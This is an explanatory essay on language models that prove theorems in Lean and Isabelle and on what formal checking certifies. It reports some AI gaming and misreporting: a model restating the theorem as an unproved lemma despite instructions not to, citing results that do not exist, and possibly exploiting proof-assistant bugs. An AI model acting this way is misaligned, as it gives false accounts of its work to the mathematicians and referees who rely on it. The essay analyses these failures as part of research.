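| Human drafts, without the automated prover | 30.3% |

Minerva is a Google language model trained on mathematical text. Its drafts were almost as useful as human ones, leading to one fewer solved problem.

Performance fell by 5.3 points without the drafts and by 9.0 points without the automated prover. Even without drafts, the method was 13.1 points ahead of the automated prover, so most of its advantage came from Codex's ability to break a theorem into claims. Jiang and colleagues point out that a sketch already looks much like an informal proof, which may be why a separate draft added fairly little.

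Variety in the drafts also helped. The experiments with human drafts used the same proof for every attempt at a problem, whereas Minerva generated 100 different ones. With 200 sketches per problem, Minerva's drafts led to proofs of 209 of miniF2F's 488 problems, and the human drafts led to proofs of 203.

Only a Minerva draft led to a proof of a 1959 Olympiad problem, which asks why $\frac{21n+4}{14n+3}$ is always in lowest terms. Minerva wrote out the two divisions of Euclid's algorithm, $21n + 4 = (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)$ and $14n + 3 = 2(7n + 1) + 1$, which show that the greatest common divisor is 1. Jiang and colleagues suspect that human proofs sometimes leave gaps too large for an automated prover to fill.

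### What a successful proof certifies

The abstract of the thesis claims more than the experiments support when it says that this method can "empower the informal proofs with rigour" by translating them into formal ones and verifying them. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to verified formal proofs. They judged 29 correct, but 16 contained a clearly wrong step and five were nonsense that only restated the conclusion.

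In 13 of these 21 flawed cases, the formal proof mostly didn't use the draft, and the automated prover succeeded without it. In the other eight, Codex dropped the wrong steps or replaced them with correct ones. This is useful for proving theorems, but a referee can't rely on a successful formalization to check the draft, because it verifies only the theorem as formally stated.

A successful proof is still some evidence that the draft is correct, especially on harder problems. When Jiang and colleagues set aside the problems that the automated prover could solve directly, 21 of the remaining 27 drafts were correct, and the other six had only small errors. Failure is much less informative, because about 60% of the human drafts for the test set never led to a formal proof, even though nearly all of them were presumably correct.

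The method could verify a draft only if every claim in the sketch faithfully formalized the matching sentence. The comments put the two side by side, but nothing checks that they agree. Each step of the proof therefore poses the same difficulty as translating a statement.

### LEAP: splitting again when a claim is too hard

*LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) builds on the same idea with more recent tools. The system works in Lean and uses a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in most experiments. It first writes an informal proof of the theorem, translates it into Lean and revises the translation in response to error messages. If this fails, the model drafts a plan that reduces the theorem to smaller lemmas and writes a formal proof sketch that assumes them. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas. Each lemma then becomes a new goal, which LEAP can split again.

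In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the attempt fails if the automated prover cannot fill a gap in the sketch. LEAP can write a new draft and sketch for that gap, or go back and try another plan. It records all its goals and plans in a graph, so a lemma proved for one plan can be reused in others. Without this reuse, its score on Lean-IMO-Bench, a new set of Olympiad-style problems, fell from 83.3% to 73.3% on the 30 basic problems and from 56.7% to 40.0% on the 30 advanced ones.

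LEAP also uses a language model as a reviewer to judge whether the proposed lemmas are easier than the goal, which Lean cannot check. Kung and colleagues tested the reviewer on only one hard problem. LEAP needed two runs to solve it with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, LEAP unfolded some definitions to get a lemma, then folded them back and returned to its original statement.

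LEAP's scores are not comparable with those of Draft, Sketch, and Prove because the models, proof assistants and problems all differ. Its gain over Gemini, its underlying model, is easier to interpret. With 128 direct attempts per problem, Gemini proved 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones. It also proved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, while LEAP proved all 12. Two other systems had already proved all 12, so LEAP's design isn't essential for problems of that level.

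Giving Gemini a correct informal proof did not change either of its Lean-IMO-Bench scores. A good draft seems to help little when the model then has to write all the formal details in one go. This fits the earlier finding that removing the automated prover hurt Draft, Sketch, and Prove more than removing the drafts did.

Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, object that systems that keep splitting lemmas can get stuck on a bad strategy. Their system plans all the lemmas at the start and revises the whole plan when some fail. It proved 11 of the same 12 Putnam problems. On miniF2F, it needed informal proofs as a starting point to solve the last two test problems.

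LEAP, like Draft, Sketch, and Prove, starts from a formal statement supplied by someone else. Lean experts wrote and checked all 60 statements in Lean-IMO-Bench by hand. LEAP has also proved nine research problems posed by Paul Erdős, using statements from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems written in Lean.

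## The thesis's conclusions, and whether AI needs machine-checked proof

In the abstract of *Language models for verifiable mathematical automation*, Jiang concludes that language models are both "a scalable power engine" for automating tasks and "an accessible bridge" between people and machines. They automate proving by writing proof steps and sketches, as in Thor and in Draft, Sketch, and Prove. They connect people to proof assistants by translating between ordinary and formal mathematics, so people can use a proof assistant without first mastering its language.

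The component papers give stronger evidence that language models can help prove theorems than that they can help people use proof assistants. Thor proved more than twice as many PISA theorems as Sledgehammer alone, but translations by models trained on MMA still needed a lot of correction by experts. None of the experiments had people use a proof assistant through a language model.

The bridge between informal and formal mathematics has improved since then. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that after about ten hours of classes he could confidently check that a model had formalized his papers correctly, even though he was probably the worst student. He and a collaborator had two joint papers formalized in Lean within a month of starting. But Taylor is a research mathematician, so his experience is weak evidence that the non-experts Jiang also hoped to reach could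 do the same.

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* left two practical problems for later work. Jiang and his coauthors wanted a stronger prover to fill the gaps in a sketch, because theirs was purely symbolic. They also wanted a more efficient way to produce good sketches, since success depended on generating many of them.

### The examiner's objection

In a December 2024 entry in *Thoughts*, a collection of posts on his website, Jiang recalls one of his examiners asking whether it might be futile to teach AI formal mathematics when mature human mathematics is "post-rigorous".

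The term comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who divides mathematical education into three stages. At the pre-rigorous stage, students learn calculus through slopes and rates of change. At the rigorous stage, they redo it with exact definitions and proofs. At the post-rigorous stage, they return to intuition, now supported by theory. For instance, they can calculate loosely with infinitely small quantities because they know how to turn the calculation into a rigorous argument when they need one.

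Jiang replied by asking his two examiners which stage the best AI had reached. They agreed it was somewhere between pre-rigorous and rigorous. He told them that, in that case, formal mathematics was "the necessary path to post-rigorous artificial intelligence".

He later found "a huge issue" with this answer: it assumed AI has to follow the human path. A second problem is that students become rigorous without ever opening a proof assistant, so even a model that did follow the human path could learn rigour from careful informal proofs. But the examiner's objection is not decisive either. By Tao's definition, post-rigorous mathematicians can still produce a rigorous argument on demand, so they can work informally only because they learned rigour first.

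### Jiang's second thoughts

By the time he wrote the post, Jiang was working full-time at the French company Mistral AI, mostly on informal reasoning. He wanted to justify the change, mainly to himself, and began by comparing how people and machines learn mathematics.

Jiang argues that intelligence depends on the amount of training data and on how accurate, informative and diverse its signal is. A good teacher gives a rich signal by helping students see where and why they went wrong and offering hints when they are stuck. Training a language model reduces all of this to a single number. People are also better than AI at identifying which part of a solution made it succeed or fail. He suspects that AI lags here because people mostly explain this aloud and seldom write it down online.

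AI's advantage is scale. A model could quickly read every mathematics preprint, though it might not understand them, and developers can run many copies of it. Knowledge passes between people much more slowly.

A popular way to exploit this scale is expert iteration, as in Thor's retraining on translated problems. It rests on the idea that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Jiang doubts that checking is much easier for AI. People have written far fewer examples of checking than of proving, so checking might be just as hard for a model, or harder. He also distrusts the theoretical argument that finding proofs requires a search of astronomical size, because people regularly find proofs hundreds of pages long.

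Jiang's doubt about checking applies to a language model that reads informal proofs. A proof assistant's kernel doesn't learn from examples, so a shortage of them doesn't affect it. The argument therefore favours formal tools in the long run, as Jiang says. He expects that people may eventually have to build a formal system with translation to and from ordinary language. He describes the pain of building one as large but constant, and prefers it to using ever more computing power on informal methods.

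He worked on informal mathematics anyway for strategic reasons. He thought the leading developers would not turn to formal methods until those became the easiest option, and that doing mathematics well required the best general models. Researchers without such models risked having a new release make their work obsolete, as OpenAI's o1 had done to work on many reasoning tasks. If informal mathematics alone led to mathematical superintelligence, he wrote, he would "(very happily)" accept that he had been wrong about the need for formality.

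His former advisor Wenda Li took a stronger view that month in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a coauthored position paper that calls formal methods indispensable.

### The return to formal mathematics at Mistral

Nine months later, Jiang was recruiting for formal mathematics again. In *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*, Jiang (2025) announced a new team that would build a prover, an autoformalizer and a proof agent "all in one model". He linked the team to Mistral's recent $2 billion funding round and did not say whether his views had changed.

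In July 2026 Mistral AI released *Leanstral 1.5*, a free model that writes proofs in Lean. It solved every problem in the validation and test sets of miniF2F. Neither Thor nor Draft, Sketch, and Prove had solved half of the test set. Leanstral 1.5 also solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition, at about $4 each.

Part of Leanstral's training resembles the richer teaching that Jiang described. The model submits a proof or disproof of a theorem, reads Lean's feedback and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In a second training setting, it works like a programmer, editing files and inspecting unfinished goals. At test time, Leanstral solved many more problems when it was allowed longer attempts. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt could use 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that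 a model reads and writes), 493 with a million and 587 with four million.

An undated speaker biography, *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*, calls him Mistral's Head of Formal Reasoning. It lists "planet-scale autoformalization" and superintelligence that is "safe and aligned by design" among his research aims, without explaining how one might lead to the other. Soon after the thesis appeared, Omohundro shared it with guaranteed-safe-ai, an online group interested in AI safety, but the replies were about o1 instead.

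### Searching for proofs in Lean

Open problems are a better test than competitions of whether formal checking helps AI discover mathematics. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems. A language model edits a Lean file that contains the theorem and a placeholder for its proof, using Lean's error messages to guide each revision. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model records its findings and the next session continues from there. The full system also ranks partial proofs and can send gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover.

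The system proved nine of the 353 statements, for a few hundred dollars of computing each, not counting failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements come from only seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. For some of the others, it proved only a part or a variant.

Problem 125 is one of the four. It concerns the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Mathematicians had wondered since 1996 whether the sums of one number from each list make up a positive share of all whole numbers. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they do not, in the sense that their share of the numbers up to $N$ comes arbitrarily close to zero for some large values of $N$. The original question was ambiguous about the kind of density,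 which came to light when the system settled a different reading first.

The model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when told not to. It also relied on supposedly established results that didn't exist. A referee might miss either fault in an informal proof, but Lean doesn't accept a proof until the model has filled every gap.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler designs on the nine solved statements. The basic loop between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean proved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the same loop with smaller Gemini models proved any. These results support Jiang's view that progress depends on the best general models. They also change the problem that *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* left open, because the model that plans a proof can now fill most of the gaps itself.

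AI models still fail in most attempts at harder problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose 68 open conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* because they seemed especially interesting and difficult. With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved two in Lean and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, often with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five.

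One of those five was a question Erdős first asked in 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The first $n$ powers of two have this property, and the largest of them is $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of $2^n$.

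Adamczewski and Bloom warn that requiring proofs in Lean may understate what models can do. A model may find a correct argument but run out of budget while formalizing standard results missing from Lean's library.

### Finding the proof first

Models can also search for a proof without using Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The OpenAI model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro found proofs of several Erdős problems, which another system, Aristotle, then formalized in Lean. The problems were easy by research standards, and one had appeared as a Chinese team-selection problem in 2012.

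The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, was much harder. OpenAI's models proved it on October 18, 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That the Lean version came after the proof suggests that the models did not need a proof assistant to find the argument, though formal proofs may have played a part in their training.

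The one-day gap also shows how quick translation has become. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) compares the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines, with a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Anthropic's AI had generated that proof, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Jiang had expected that bridging informal and formal mathematics would be a large, painful project. General-purpose models now do much of that work, so developers can search informally and still check the result in Lean.

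On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company's model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error, and none of those papers had Lean code. They make up less than 1% of the 432 papers without Lean code, but experts have probably read few of the rest closely.

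At this volume, the main reason for formal checking is trust. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research papers, argues that proofs discovered by AI are exactly the ones that need a machine check. Its main example is an Erdős problem that a version of Gemini Deep Think had solved by itself. The Lean proof is 8,513 lines long.

### What a Lean check shows

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, argues in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean code written by AI carries an important signal, but only after people have tested it.

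They first have to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. About 38 of OpenAI's 290 Lean files have a different problem, which is that they omit the statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

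Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

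Somebody also has to compile the code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could confirm that it compiled only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Software can handle some of the other risks. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses a checker called Comparator, which starts from a trusted copy of the statement. It rejects a submission that changes the statement, redefines any term in it or adds an axiom, and then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. People must still approve the trusted copy, and the kernel can have bugs. Buzzard notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that could let a false theorem through.

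### Why people should be able to read the proofs

Mathematicians may still be unsatisfied with a proof that passes all these tests. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself. Such study can also improve how a proof is presented, as it did with the 1931 problem. Bloom already knew the disproof was correct, but while trying to understand it he found a more natural way to present it, in terms of lattices (regular grids of points).

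Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, objects to treating formal proofs like the output of a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. "Proofs are not compiled code!" he writes in *AI and Isabelle*, a set of undated slides. Source code is precise, whereas mathematical texts contain gaps and errors that a translation may carry over or hide. A model might also exploit a bug in the proof assistant. And formal proofs, unlike machine instructions, can be readable.

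In Paulson's own trials, Claude translated the fair game theorem, a result about betting strategies, from Lean to Isabelle in a few hours without help, but Paulson had "no idea whether it is correct". He also had Claude translate a 214-line proof of Feuerbach's theorem, about circles associated with a triangle, from another proof assistant. The translation ran to nearly 1,500 lines, which he cut to 900, partly by automatic means.

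He recommends Isabelle, which he created, for this kind of cleaning up because Sledgehammer can replace a model's long-winded steps with shorter ones.
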